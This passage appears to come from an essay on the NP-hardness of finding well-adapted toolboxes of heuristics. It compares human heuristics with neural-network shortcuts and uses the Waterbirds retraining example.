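Finding a well-adapted toolbox remains NP-hard with only two actions, with a single heuristic, with a very low minimum for er, and even with a guarantee that a good enough toolbox exists. Rich and colleagues also considered starting with a well-adapted toolbox and changing the environment by one event, situation or action at a time. Finding a new toolbox after each change is still NP-hard, because a small change in the environment may require a complete rearrangement of the toolbox. A process that accepts only small improvements can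 get stuck with a poor toolbox.

Rich and colleagues argue that evolution does not explain why people have good heuristics unless someone can say what made the search for them feasible. They do not conclude that people lack good heuristics. Luck is a poor explanation, just as it would be for a coin that landed tails 100 times in a row. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and the environments in which people evolved may have been much easier. Rich and colleagues accept this possibility, but say that supporters of the theory must then specify what made those environments easier. This seems fair, since the same supporters use NP-hardness as an argument against their rivals.

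The proofs concern toolboxes of simple heuristics, so they do not directly apply to training a neural network. They do undermine the idea that evolution has reliably given people the right rules while training leaves networks with whatever happens to work, because neither process is guaranteed in general to find a good rule, even where one exists. Calling either human heuristics or network shortcuts well adapted requires evidence about the particular rules and environments involved.

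Waterbirds also shows that an ordinary case can be much easier than the worst case. When the background stopped being informative, most of the network could stay as it was. Fitting new weights to its existing features is easy, because with this kind of error measure, small improvements lead to the best weights without getting stuck. The network had already done the hard part in earlier training, when it learned features for the birds as well as the scenery.
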